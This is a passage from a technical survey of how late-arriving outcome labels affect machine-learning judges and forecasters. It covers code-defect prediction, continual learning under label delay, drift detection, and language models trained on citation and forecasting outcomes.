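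In an offline test on 668 million training examples, Ktena and colleagues measured how much each method improved on always predicting the average click rate. With the larger of their two models, the improvement was 7.8 percent for uncorrected training, 12.1 percent for Chapelle's method, and about 13.5 percent for both new corrections. In a week-long live test, the new corrections raised revenue per thousand requests by about 55 percent over uncorrected training. The benefit varies a lot between settings, though. On a public dataset of purchases, a simple model scored about 17.3 percent whether it used no correction, Chapelle's method, or the formula for b.

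Code defects are a harder case because they surface slowly. The formula works once late positives from old cases arrive as fast as new cases create false negatives, but it fails just after a change of agent. Suppose the team switches to a new coding agent that submits the same number of changes every day, with the defect rate and discovery times of the worked example. After 30 days, only 21 percent of its defects have surfaced, because none of its changes is more than 30 days old. The formula gives a defect rate of 2.1 percent instead of 10. Chapelle's method accounts for each case's age, so it avoids this error if its discovery curve is right.

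The relabelling in Cabral and colleagues' study is a compromise between waiting and training immediately. After 90 days, the model trains on the case with a clean label. If a defect surfaces later, the model trains on the case again with the corrected label, but this doesn't erase what it learned from the first one.

### Revising the verdict during the wait

A team can also use the waiting period itself. *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification* (Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet, 2020) builds on a procedure it calls continuous re-evaluation. While a case's label is pending, the current model keeps making new predictions for it, since labels for other cases have arrived and the model may have improved. When the true label arrives, the procedure divides the waiting period into equal parts and calculates the accuracy of the predictions in each part.

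For code, this would mean asking the judge again about changes that have already landed. The column rename that a judge approved in March might look risky in April, once the judge can see the new reporting service. The team could then fix the problem before the reports break.

Predictions don't always become more accurate during the wait. In a test on electricity prices, one method that compares each case with similar recent ones became less accurate during parts of it. Grzenda and colleagues therefore take a weighted average of accuracy over the wait, in which the first prediction has weight 1 and the weights fall steadily to 1/α at the end. α should be 1 for bus arrival times on a display, which matter equally throughout, and larger for bankruptcy warnings, which are worth more when they come early. It should also be large for a code judge, because the decision to land the change depends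 on the first verdict.

Re-evaluation doesn't make any label arrive sooner, and the team still has to choose W. If a change never fails, its waiting period ends when the team decides to call it clean.

### When discovery itself speeds up or slows down

Chapelle's method and Twitter's both use past patterns in how defects surface to correct for those still hidden. If those patterns change, the correction can introduce its own error.

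Suppose that better bug-finding tools cut the mean discovery time from 60 days to 30, while the defect rate stays at 10 percent. The team now finds 63 percent of the defects by day 30, or 6.3 percent of all changes. If it still divides by the old figure of 39 percent, it estimates a defect rate of 16 percent, and the coding agent seems to have become much worse even though its defect rate hasn't changed. If discovery slows to a mean of 120 days instead, the estimate falls to 5.6 percent and the agent seems to have improved.

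It is hard to tell from recent cases whether the defect rate or the discovery time has changed. In the first days after a change lands, the expected share of changes with a known defect is roughly the defect rate times the number of days elapsed, divided by the mean discovery time in days. A high defect rate with slow discovery can therefore look like a low rate with fast discovery. Among 1,000 changes that are 10 days old, a 10 percent defect rate with a 60-day mean produces about 15 known defects, and a 20 percent rate with a 120-day mean produces about 16. The difference becomes clear only after months, and by then the discovery time may have changed again.

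Real projects show this ambiguity. In Camel, the share of changes labeled defective fell from about 40 percent to less than 10 percent during the study. Cabral and colleagues suggest that the software may have matured or that defects may have been found faster in the project's early years. Song and Minku found that defect discovery tended to slow as projects aged, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between the length of a project's history and the typical delay. They suggest that larger codebases make defects harder to fix, or that early code gets more scrutiny.

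When the number of defects found rises suddenly, the dates of discovery can help show whether detection improved or the code got worse. A new bug-finding tool that searches the whole codebase should uncover more defects in both old and new changes from the day the team installs it. A worse coding agent should raise the count only among changes it wrote. The two causes are much harder to tell apart when the rise is gradual.

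A more direct solution is to inspect some of the silent changes. *A Practical Human Labeling Method for Online Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Song, Minku and colleagues, 2023) proposes that practitioners inspect the changes most likely to be defective. This is a good way to find defects, but those changes aren't representative, so estimating the overall rate requires a random sample. In the worked example, a team that inspects 300 random changes that have been silent for 30 days should find about 19 defects, which gives the rate of hidden defects with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. This estimate doesn't depend on the discovery time, but it will be too low if the inspectors miss defects that would later cause failures.

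## Which continual-learning methods help when labels arrive late?

By the time a code change gets its outcome label, the team has collected months of newer changes that don't have one, and it has to decide which of the old and new changes to train the judge on. Continual learning is the study of models that keep training as new cases arrive, instead of training once on a fixed dataset.

The best-known problem with continual learning is forgetting. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on current cases, but does nothing to preserve its accuracy on cases it no longer sees. A judge that trains for a month on documentation changes may get worse at database changes. The usual remedy is replay, in which the team stores old labeled cases and mixes some into each round of training.

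Some forgetting is useful under drift. After the new reporting service goes live, the team doesn't want to keep training the judge on old cases in which column renames were safe. Replay therefore needs a good rule for choosing which old cases to repeat, and late labels make that choice harder.

### The training loop with a delay

In the standard experiment, the model predicts labels for a batch of cases, then receives the true labels and trains on them. With a delay of d steps, each step brings a new unlabelled batch and the labels for the batch from d steps earlier. The experimenter grades the model on the new batch, but the model can train only on labels for batches at least d steps old. The d most recent batches, including the new one, have no labels yet.

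*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, by Botos Csaba, Wenxuan Zhang and colleagues, is a large test of this loop. It dates from 2023 and used ResNet18, a small image classifier, so it is best read as history rather than as a guide to current language models. Its four data streams were CLOC (39 million photos, for which the model predicts the location), CGLM (landmark photos), FMoW (satellite images) and Yearbook (school portraits, which the model sorts into male and female). Labels arrived 0, 10, 50 or 100 steps late, where each step was a batch of 128 images (64 for CGLM).

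The baseline method ignores the unlabelled images. At each step it trains on the newest labelled batch and a random sample from a memory of about 500,000 older images. On CLOC, its accuracy fell from 20.2 percent without delay to 11.7 percent with a delay of 100 steps. A delay of 10 steps caused about half of that drop. On CGLM, accuracy fell by 7.8 points with a delay of 10 steps and by 9.3 points with a delay of 100 steps, so more than four fifths of the drop came from the first 10 steps.

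These delays are tiny compared with the length of the stream. CLOC has roughly 300,000 steps, so 10 steps is a few thousandths of a percent of it, and the world's photos can't have changed much in that time. Csaba and colleagues cite a likelier explanation from earlier work, which is that images of the same category arrive in bursts. If labels are immediate, a model can do well by guessing that the next photo shows the same place as the last few, without using the image, but even a short delay removes this shortcut.

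Something similar could happen in code review, because defects cluster in some projects. A judge with same-day labels could start flagging everything during a week with many defects. With 90-day labels, it would adjust to that week three months later.

Shortening the delay from 100 steps to 50 would gain only 1.1 points on CLOC and 0.5 on CGLM. A team in this position would have to get its labels almost immediately to recover most of the loss.

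### Does more computation or unlabelled data help?

Taking more training steps per batch recovered only part of the lost accuracy, probably because the extra steps just fit the model more closely to old labels.

The new images show what the current cases look like, even without labels, and Csaba and colleagues tried three established ways to use them:

- Pseudo-labelling uses a slowly updated copy of the model to guess the labels of the new images, then trains the main model on these guesses.
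- Self-supervised learning trains the model on a task that needs no labels, such as recognising that two altered versions of an image come from the same original.
- Test-time adaptation adjusts a temporary copy of the model just before it predicts, typically so that its predictions on the new batch become more confident.

When every method got the same number of training passes, pseudo-labelling, self-supervised learning and test-time adaptation mostly did worse than the baseline. The first two need about twice as many passes per step as the baseline, so the baseline could use the difference to train more on true labels. On CGLM with a delay of 10 steps, the better of pseudo-labelling and self-supervised learning increased the loss from delay by 29 percent, and test-time adaptation increased it by 77 percent. The exceptions were on Yearbook, where test-time adaptation recovered 4 to 11 percent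 of the loss and the other two gained at most 2.3 points.

Test-time adaptation may have failed because it was designed for a model that has finished training and a fixed test distribution. Here the model was still learning, and each new batch had only a few images to adapt to.

Because of the budget rule, the comparison shows only that a training pass on an old image with its true label was usually worth more than one on a new image without a label. The new images are still useful, and the paper's own method benefits greatly from them with almost no extra computation.

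### Replaying the old cases that resemble the new ones

The method is called Importance Weighted Memory Sampling (IWMS). It uses the new images only to decide which old ones to replay. For a code judge, the steps would be as follows:

1. A new change arrives, and the judge predicts its outcome. The team keeps the judge's internal representation of the change, a list of numbers called a feature vector.
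2. The method finds all stored changes whose true label matches the predicted one. If the prediction is "defective", it considers only old changes that proved defective.
3. It measures how similar each of these is to the new change, using the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors.
4. It draws old changes at random, with a higher probability for the more similar ones.
5. The judge trains on the changes drawn, with their true labels. They take the place of the newest labelled batch.

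The method stores each case's feature vector when the case arrives and doesn't recompute it as the model changes. This leaves the vectors slightly out of date, but the similarity search takes less than 1 percent of the computation needed to run the model on the same cases.

The effect is close to reweighting the March labels to match the June mix of cases. Replaying old changes at random would train the judge mostly on routine edits, while IWMS would make database changes a much larger share of its training as soon as more of them began to arrive.

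The table gives the baseline's loss of accuracy from delay, in percentage points, and the share of it that IWMS recovered.

| Stream | Loss at 10 steps | Loss at 50 | Loss at 100 | Recovered at 10 | Recovered at 50 | Recovered at 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLOC | 4.5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| CGLM | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| FMoW | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 140% | 67% | 45% |
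| Yearbook | 5.0 | 20.5 | 34.0 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

(The FMoW figures for longer delays are uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper gives the losses at 50 and 100 steps as 5.2 and 7.4 points.)

A recovery of 100 percent means that a method matches the baseline without delay, not that the delay has stopped mattering. That baseline trains on the newest labelled batch at every step and overfits to it. On CGLM, replacing that batch with IWMS's selection raised accuracy by 8.5 points at a delay of 10 steps and 9.1 points at 100. Replacing it with randomly chosen old images also helped considerably. So some of the gain comes from no longer concentrating on the latest labels, and a model with immediate labels might benefit from that too. This would also explain how IWMS could recover 140 percent on FMoW.

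The forgetting tests support this reading. On older CGLM images held out from training, the model trained with IWMS was about twice as accurate as the baseline, even when the baseline had no delay. Memory size mattered less, since cutting it from 80,000 images to 10,000 changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

For a code judge, the newest outcome labels shouldn't get extra weight just because they arrived today. If they are 90 days late, they describe a single week three months ago.

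### Why it fails on Yearbook

In the Yearbook portraits, men's appearance changed in the 1970s. With no label delay, the model's accuracy dipped and quickly recovered as labels for the new portraits came in. With a delay of 100 steps, a third of the stream, its accuracy stayed flat until those labels arrived.

IWMS can't shorten that wait, because it only chooses among cases that already have labels. If the memory contains no portraits of men with the new hairstyles, the model can't learn about those hairstyles from older portraits. Csaba and colleagues attribute the failure to the short stream and to the difficulty of the task without prior knowledge of fashion.

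The matching rule in the second step probably makes things worse. If the model mistakes a long-haired man for a woman, IWMS retrieves old portraits of women who resemble him and trains on those, which reinforces the mistake. The column renames in June would cause the same problem. The judge would predict "no defect", IWMS would retrieve similar renames from March labeled "no defect", and the judge would become more confident in a rule that is no longer true.

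So, like reweighting, the method can help a great deal with covariate shift but not with concept drift.

### Reusing labels where nothing has changed

Concept drift rarely affects every kind of case. The reporting service makes column renames dangerous but has no effect on spelling corrections, so March's labels for spelling corrections are still valid. If a team could tell which kinds of case were unaffected, it could trust the old labels for those and be careful with old labels for the rest.

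Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Region Enhanced Online Learning Method for Intermediate Verification Latency*, propose a method for this called DUST. For each case, it looks at similar cases from two periods, the older ones with labels and the recent ones without. It then compares the averages of their features. If a region is stable, the two averages should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

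Δ = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) · (c₁ − c₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (c₁ − c₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of old and recent cases, c₁ and c₂ are their average features, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary. If nothing has changed, Δ follows a chi-square distribution, so the team can look up how large a value would be surprising.

Suppose the only feature is length, and the similar changes averaged 50 lines in March and 54 in June, with 200 changes in each period and a standard deviation of 20 lines. Then Δ = 100 × (4/20)² = 4. This exceeds 3.84, the 5 percent threshold for one feature, so DUST would treat the region as drifting.

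DUST uses the result in two ways. When a new case arrives, it takes a vote among similar old cases and trains on the winning label immediately if the vote is clear enough. With two possible outcomes, the winning label needs a simple majority if Δ is zero, 71 percent of the vote if Δ is halfway to the threshold, and a unanimous vote if Δ is at the threshold. When a late label arrives, DUST trains on the case twice if its region looks stable and once otherwise. It still uses cases from drifting regions because the test may have misclassified those regions.

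Zhong and colleagues tested DUST on 22 simulated and 11 real streams, with each label arriving 1,000 cases late. On the real streams, a random forest averaged 61.99 percent accuracy when it simply waited for labels, 63.18 percent with DUST, and 78.88 percent when labels arrived without delay. DUST therefore recovered about 7 percent of the accuracy lost to the delay. On the simulated streams it recovered about 18 percent. The choice of model mattered at least as much, since a neural network that simply waited for labels averaged 63.93 percent on the real streams, better than the random forest with DUST.

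A more basic limitation is that the stability test uses only the features, so it misses concept drift that leaves them unchanged. In one of the paper's simulations, the features are uniformly distributed before and after the drift, and only the labeling rule changes. Roughly 80 percent of the cases that the test classified as stable were stable. But a calculation from the two rules shows that 84 percent of all cases were stable, so classifying every case as stable would have done as well.

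For the column renames, DUST could perform worse than waiting for the labels. The region containing the renames passes the test, the vote labels them "no defect", and the judge immediately trains on that false label. It then trains twice on each "no defect" label that arrives late for a rename made before the change.

DUST also had trouble with gradual drift, where old and new conditions overlap for a while. Zhong and colleagues recommend lighter methods for applications that need fast answers and have more than 100 features, and a language model's representation of a code change usually has hundreds or thousands.

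### Detecting drift from late labels

If the team can't tell from the features that renames have become dangerous, it has to find out from the judge's errors. A drift detector automates this by monitoring the error rate and raising an alarm when the rate changes by more than chance would explain. Many systems then discard the old model and train a new one.

*Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (Alencar, Cassales and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the effect of label delay with a simulated stream of 100,000 loan applications in which the approval rule changes abruptly four times. Delaying the labels lowered the model's accuracy from 81.12 to 66.33 percent and slowed its recovery after each change.

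In the main experiments, 16 versions of drift detectors monitored seven kinds of simulated stream, again with four changes each. When labels arrived 10,000 cases late, most detectors found most of the changes. On one stream, the widely used detector ADWIN raised exactly four alarms, on average 10,032 cases after each change. The first labels from the new conditions arrived after 10,000 cases, so ADWIN needed only about 32 of them to detect the change, and a better detector could have raised the alarm at most about 32 cases sooner.

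Some detectors have much shorter delays only because they raise so many false alarms. On the same stream, one based on the Wilcoxon rank-sum test had an average delay of nearly zero, but it raised about 2,450 alarms for four changes. With that many alarms, one is likely to go off just after a real change by chance.

Detectors that don't use labels can raise an alarm before the labels arrive. One of them, STUDD, trains a second model to imitate the first and raises an alarm when the imitation gets worse. On seven streams, each with four changes, it typically found no changes on five streams, one on another, and two on the last. Detectors that don't use labels also have the same limitation as DUST's stability test.

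Missing labels caused a different problem from late ones. On the stream where ADWIN had raised four alarms, the older detector DDM also raised four when labels were late, but it raised nearly 380 in a separate test where 99 percent of labels never arrived. In code review, rejected changes never get an outcome label, so a detector's settings may need adjusting when the judge becomes stricter and rejects more.

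When ADWIN raised its alarm, the new conditions had already lasted 10,000 cases, but only 32 of those cases had labels. A team that discards its judge then has almost nothing to train a new one on. It would usually do better to keep the old judge for the kinds of case that still show normal error rates and send the rest to human reviewers while labels accumulate. The team can also use the alarm to identify roughly which stored labels are stale.

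### Choosing which cases to label early

A team can pay someone to inspect a change now instead of waiting for its label. Active learning is the study of which cases are worth that expense. A typical rule picks the cases the judge is least certain about.

Inspections take time too, so the usual rules can lead a learner to request the same information twice. *Active learning for data streams*, a 2023 survey, explains that this happens because the learner can't update its estimate of what is useful until the first label arrives. Suppose the judge is unsure about a column rename and requests an inspection that takes five days. If a similar rename arrives the next day, the judge is just as unsure and requests another inspection.

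A team can also skip an inspection it needs. Suppose it trains only on cases from the last 60 days and an inspection takes 30 days. A well-understood rename from 40 days ago makes a new inspection look unnecessary, but by the time the new label could arrive, the old case will be 70 days old and no longer in the training data.

A team can avoid both mistakes by estimating how useful each label will be on the day it arrives. To do this, it leaves out the cases that will be too old by then, fills in the pending requests with the labels it expects, and estimates how much one more label would add. This requires a reasonable estimate of how long inspections take, and the expected labels are only guesses. After a sudden drift, those guesses are most likely to be wrong where the team most needs new labels, so it should also inspect some changes chosen at random.

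### Separate models for fast and slow labels

Once a team inspects some cases, it has two sets of labels with different delays. Card fraud departments have long worked this way. Each day, investigators check a few of the most suspicious transactions and quickly learn whether they were fraudulent. For the rest, the bank has to wait until customers have had time to dispute a charge.

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues train one model on the investigators' recent labels and another on the delayed ones, then average their estimated probabilities of fraud. In their experiments, this gave more accurate alerts than the simplest approach, which is to train a single model on all the labels.

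There are two reasons to keep delayed and recent labels separate. Delayed labels are far more numerous, so in a combined training set they outweigh the recent ones, which carry most of the information about new kinds of fraud. Recent labels are also unrepresentative, because investigators see only transactions that the system has already flagged. A model trained only on recent labels therefore learns to distinguish fraud from false alarms, but not from ordinary purchases.

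A software company could do the same with one model for changes that humans inspected this week and another for changes whose 90 days have passed. The averaging weights would be worth testing, since the recent model should count for more just after a drift. The analogy is imperfect because an investigator can phone the cardholder and learn the truth, whereas a code reviewer can only predict whether the change will fail. The recent model would be trained on those predictions, so it may learn the reviewers' blind spots along with their knowledge.

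### Recalibrating a language-model judge

The experiments above all update a conventional classifier. Teams that use a language model as the judge often can't or don't want to change its weights, so they rewrite the prompt instead.

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of maintenance. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and Google's Gemma 4, which scored chatbot conversations from online shopping for bias, toxicity and unwelcome personalisation. Human annotators had already scored the same conversations from 1 to 5. Each run had 500 conversation turns. After turn 214, the experimenters abruptly changed the mix, for example from mostly low-scoring conversations to higher-scoring ones.

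At set points in the stream, an optimiser revised the judge's prompt using the human scores collected so far. One optimiser had a stronger model write twelve new scoring rubrics, six from scratch and six as revisions of the current one, and kept the one that did best on a sample of past cases. Another searched for a good set of scored examples to include in the prompt.

The shift reduced the benefit of these revisions in every configuration. In the streams that began with low scores, the GPT judge with a rewritten rubric had a typical error 58 percent below the original prompt's just before the shift and 12 percent above it just after. By the end of the stream, after two more revisions, its error was 25 percent below. The best Gemma configuration's error was 59 percent below the original prompt's just before the shift, 31 percent below just after, and 51 percent below at the end. Kleinkop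 and colleagues describe this as a partial recovery.

The prompts seem to have become specialised for the cases they were tuned on, though the experiment doesn't establish that as the cause. This would resemble the image classifier's overfitting to its newest labelled batch. The language model's weights stay the same, so it hasn't forgotten anything in the technical sense, but a rubric written for one mix of conversations can still work poorly on another.

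Revising the prompt whenever recent errors exceeded a threshold generally worked better than revising it on a fixed schedule. With the most sensitive setting, the rewritten-rubric judge had an average error of 0.47 points over the whole stream, compared with 0.53 on the schedule.

None of these labels were delayed, since each human score was available as soon as the judge had given its own. Kleinkop and colleagues leave delayed, sparse and noisy feedback to future work. The drift was also of a milder kind, because only the mix of conversations changed and each conversation kept the same human score. *PromptOps* therefore repeats part of the earlier work with language-model judges, showing that they lose accuracy under drift and can regain some of it with new labels. It doesn't test how much accuracy they lose when labels are delayed, or whether a method like IWMS would reduce that loss. A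 close equivalent of IWMS would be to fill the prompt with old cases that resemble the new ones, along with their outcomes.

The first revision after the shift came at turn 265 and could use 51 labels from the new mix. If every label had arrived 100 turns late, that revision would have had none, and it might have tuned the prompt even more closely to the old mix. The next revision came at turn 417, so the judge would have scored 203 of the 286 turns after the shift, instead of 51, with prompts based entirely on cases from before the shift.

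## How well do models trained on past outcomes predict later ones?

Unlike *PromptOps*, several studies from 2025 and 2026 train language models on outcomes that took days, months or years to arrive, then test them on later cases. Most use archived cases with known outcomes. The alternative is a live stream, where the model makes predictions and is trained on the outcomes as they arrive.

With an archive, researchers can train a judge on years of outcomes in one run. They train on cases from before a certain date and test on later ones. To imitate a real deployment, they must also leave out every label that hadn't arrived by that date. If labels take 90 days, a code judge that starts work on 1 June can learn only from changes made up to 3 March. If researchers split the archive only by the date of the change, the judge also learns from changes made in May, whose labels don't arrive until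 August. Its test score then understates how much the delay would hurt its predictions.

### Predicting which paper gets more citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained language models as judges that read the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two research papers and predict which one has more citations. They used 720,341 pairs of papers posted on the preprint site arXiv by the end of 2024. The papers in each pair were from the same narrow field and were published around the same time. The less cited paper had at least 8 fewer citations than the other, and at least 30 percent fewer.

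The training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For each pair, the model makes several attempts, reasoning before it answers. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and training makes the attempts that score above the average for that pair more likely.

One test used 1,000 unseen pairs from the same period as the training data, and the other used 904 pairs of papers from 2025. The judge compared each pair twice, with the order swapped, and scored only if it was right both times. Guessing at random gives 25 percent, and always choosing the first paper gives zero. The table shows six of the eight models, and each name includes the number of parameters in billions (B).

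| Model | Same period, untrained | Same period, trained | 2025, untrained | 2025, trained | Gain, same period | Gain, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7% | 82.7% | 71.7% | 83.1% | 13.0 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1% | 77.3% | 64.7% | 80.9% | 19.2 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5% | 81.5% | 59.3% | 73.9% | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.2% | 79.9% | 56.1% | 72.5% | 21.7 | 16.4 |
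| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 76.6% | 47.1% | 68.8% | 26.4 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.3% | 57.9% | 45.5% | 58.7% | 11.6 | 13.3 |

The Qwen3-30B judge scored as well on the later papers as on the earlier ones. With tests of this size, the difference between its two scores has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the tests could miss a small drop. The Qwen2.5-32B judge was trained on the same pairs, but its score fell by 7.6 points, which is far too much to be chance.

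But the untrained Qwen2.5-32B had never learned from these citation labels, and its score also fell, by 4.2 points. More than half of the trained judge's fall may therefore have nothing to do with stale labels. The gain from training shrank by the other 3.4 points. For Qwen3-30B, the gain shrank by 1.6 points, even though its raw score rose slightly. The gain shrank for seven of the eight models.

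This comparison is rough because part of each gain comes from learning to give the same answer when the papers swap places, a skill that shouldn't go out of date.

### How comparable are the two tests?

Tong and colleagues used citation counts from 22 July 2026, when the 2025 papers were only about 7 to 19 months old. They acknowledge that some papers start slowly and become influential later. The later test therefore measures early attention, and some of its winners may eventually be overtaken.

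The short counting period may also make the test easier. In computer science and physics, both tests required a gap of at least 32 citations. A paper that is 32 citations ahead after a year is probably a more obvious success than one that took ten years to build the same lead. In mathematics and the remaining fields, the 2025 test required a gap of only 12, which could make those pairs harder. Both tests leave out pairs with similar citation counts, so neither score measures how often the judge would be right about two papers picked at random.

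The training labels are also newer than the 2024 end date suggests. The judge's prompt gives the date as 10 December 2025, so the citation counts probably date from about then. If so, the labels for pairs of 2024 papers include citations from most of 2025 and reflect what researchers valued during the test period. A judge deployed in January 2025 couldn't have learned from those labels. The experiment therefore shows how a judge with nearly up-to-date labels handles new papers, which is easier than judging them with year-old labels.

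Leakage could explain why the two Qwen families differ. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, before any of the 2025 papers existed. The Qwen3 versions came out on 30 July and 6 August 2025, so their original training data could have included papers from the first half of the year. To check this, Tong and colleagues looked separately at papers from September to December 2025. The trained Qwen3-30B scored 81.4 percent on those 194 pairs and 83.4 percent on the 638 pairs from January to July. That difference is within the noise, so earlier exposure to the papers can't explain much of the judge's score.

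The Qwen3 models may still have had an advantage because their training data included more recent research. A model trained on papers from early 2025 can better predict which topics will be popular that autumn. If this is the reason, a newer underlying model can partly make up for older outcome labels. But the two model families differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't confirm this explanation.

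The judge's score fell more when the field changed than when the year changed. When Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B only on computer science, it scored 70.9 percent on physics, compared with 81.2 percent after training on all fields. The judge trained on all fields scored 70.6 percent on 160 pairs of biology papers from another preprint site. A new kind of case may therefore reduce a judge's accuracy more than labels that are a year old.

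### Are citations the right outcome?

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations as a training target because citations take years to accumulate and reflect the journal's prestige and the authors' connections as well as the idea. Reviewers also can't see citations when they decide whether an idea is worth pursuing.

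Tong and colleagues addressed part of this objection with controlled tests. In one, both papers in each of 541 pairs were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same quarter. In another, the paired papers had closely matched topics. Training still raised the Qwen3 models' scores by 8.3 to 11.8 points. But two papers by the same professor can differ in co-authors and venue, and these tests don't control for the delay.

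Gong and colleagues use a different label, the standing of the journal that accepted the article. In each of eight social sciences, experts sorted journals into four tiers. The researchers reduced each article to a short pitch stating its research question and theoretical framing, and trained models to predict the tier from the pitch. They tested the models on articles published after 30 June 2025. Guessing would score 25 percent, and the best model in each field scored between 55.0 percent (public administration) and 85.5 percent (psychology). In management, the best model scored 59.2 percent. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6 percent on the 89 of 120 pitches where the vote wasn't tied.

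A journal's decision comes sooner than citations and is closer to the choice a reviewer makes. But it is still a human verdict, like the expert's decision in the medical example. If the aim is to find research that later proves useful, the journal tier is only a proxy, and models trained on it may learn the editors' biases. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models could inherit a preference for incremental work.

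In a more direct test of drift, they trained Qwen3-30B on 3,368 management articles from 2015 to 2020 and evaluated it on the same 120 recent pitches. It scored 46.7 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for the same model trained on recent articles. The difference is 14 pitches, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The older training set was also smaller than the main management set of 4,479 articles, which may account for some of the loss.

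The model trained on older articles predicted the top tier about 50 percent too often. Gong and colleagues think the signs of a good idea stayed the same while journals became more selective, as submissions grew and acceptance rates fell. If they are right, a team could correct an old judge by collecting just enough new labels to adjust its threshold. If the signs of quality have changed too, the judge needs full retraining. Checking whether the old model still ranks recent articles in the right order would help distinguish these cases.

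A rising bar would affect Tong and colleagues' judge less, because it only chooses the better of two papers. If every paper starts to get fewer citations, the same paper in each pair still gets more. This may be one reason their scores held up better, though the gap in time was also much shorter. For code review, this suggests that a judge could still rank changes by risk after the overall defect rate changes, even if its approval threshold is out of date.

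In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that citations combine many people's preferences and can't show what any one researcher values. Their method also uses late evidence without changing the judge's weights. The judge scores a research proposal with a written rubric, using only information available at the time. A second model uses the later evidence to diagnose the judge's mistakes and revise the rubric. The researchers keep a revision only if it contains no leaked outcomes and improves results on held-out cases. A team that can't retrain its language-model judge could use late defect labels in a similar way.

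### Forecasters trained on resolved events

Forecasting questions have clearer outcomes than research papers, because an event either happens by a certain date or doesn't. The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25.

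In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the negative Brier score as its reward. They used 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and later added about 100,000 software-generated questions. For each Polymarket question, they chose a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date.

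All the predictions in their test came after the last training question had resolved. This is the strict kind of split, since a real forecaster could have had every training label on the first day of the test.

The model trained on each question only once, in chronological order. When the researchers repeated the questions, it overfitted badly because it had already learned how the events turned out. Replay, which helped the image classifiers, is therefore riskier for forecasters. An election happens only once, whereas a landmark appears in many different photos, so a model can memorise the election result instead of learning how to predict it.

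A single outcome is also weak evidence about a probability, so how the reward is calculated matters. Standard GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards for the same question, which weakens the penalty for a confident mistake. Without other safeguards, a model trained this way put 39.3 percent of its forecasts below 10 percent or above 90 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for a model trained without the division.

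In a second study, *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated questions. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Another language model read later news to determine what happened, and the researchers discarded questions it couldn't resolve with high confidence. The training predictions were dated from July 2024 to January 2025, and the test predictions from 1 February 2025 onwards.

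The data are split by prediction date. Some questions took several weeks to resolve, so labels for predictions made in late January could have arrived after the test period began, and a live forecaster would have had to start that period without them.

The table gives the Brier scores from both studies. On Polymarket, the trained model's score combines seven forecasts for each question.

| Test questions | Untrained model | Trained model | Comparison |
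| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polymarket, 1,265 | 0.215 | 0.190 | Market price: 0.151 |
| Metaculus (a forecasting site), 293 | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B, untrained: 0.211 |
| Generated questions, 500 | 0.243 | 0.198 | Qwen3-235B, untrained: 0.226 |

On the Polymarket questions, training closed about two fifths of the gap between the model and the market. The trained model also beat OpenAI's o1, a much larger 2024 model that scored 0.202. In the later study, the trained model beat an untrained one with seven times as many parameters.

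Much of the improvement in *Future-as-Label* may come from better calibration. A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. On the Metaculus questions, the untrained model's average logarithmic score was −0.721, worse than the −0.693 it would have received for answering 50 percent every time. Training reduced its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10.

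Learning to be less confident should stay useful for a long time, but learning that a certain politician usually wins may not. If most of the gain came from calibration, these results are weak evidence that the other things a model learns from old outcomes stay useful. The results are also averaged over the whole test period, so they don't show whether accuracy declined as the questions got further in time from the training data.

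### Learning from a live stream

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained forecasters on events that hadn't happened yet. Their system repeats the same steps every day:

1. It collects about 2,000 possible questions from 72 websites, removes unsuitable ones, and selects 500 from a balanced mix of subjects. One asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range on a certain day.
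2. At 20:00, the model starts forecasting events that should resolve the next day. It makes four attempts at each question and has to search the web at least once each time.
3. The system stores the question, the time, the searches and their results, and the forecast.
4. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the outcomes and gives each stored forecast its negative Brier score as a reward.
5. It updates the model with GRPO, using the stored forecasts and their rewards.

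Over five days, an average of 35.65 percent of questions had no available outcome at 20:30. Some events had been postponed or cancelled, and some websites were late to publish. The system discards these questions, leaving about 320 of 500 each day. This avoids recording a late answer as a "no", but it also means the system never learns from events whose results take longer to appear, and those may differ from the rest.

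Han and colleagues trained three small models for eight days and saved a copy after each day's update. They tested the untrained originals and all the saved copies on the same 500 questions in a single day. Accuracy generally rose from one copy to the next, and calibration error gradually fell. The trained models also did better than the originals on a separate five-day benchmark with other types of question, and in some cases beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

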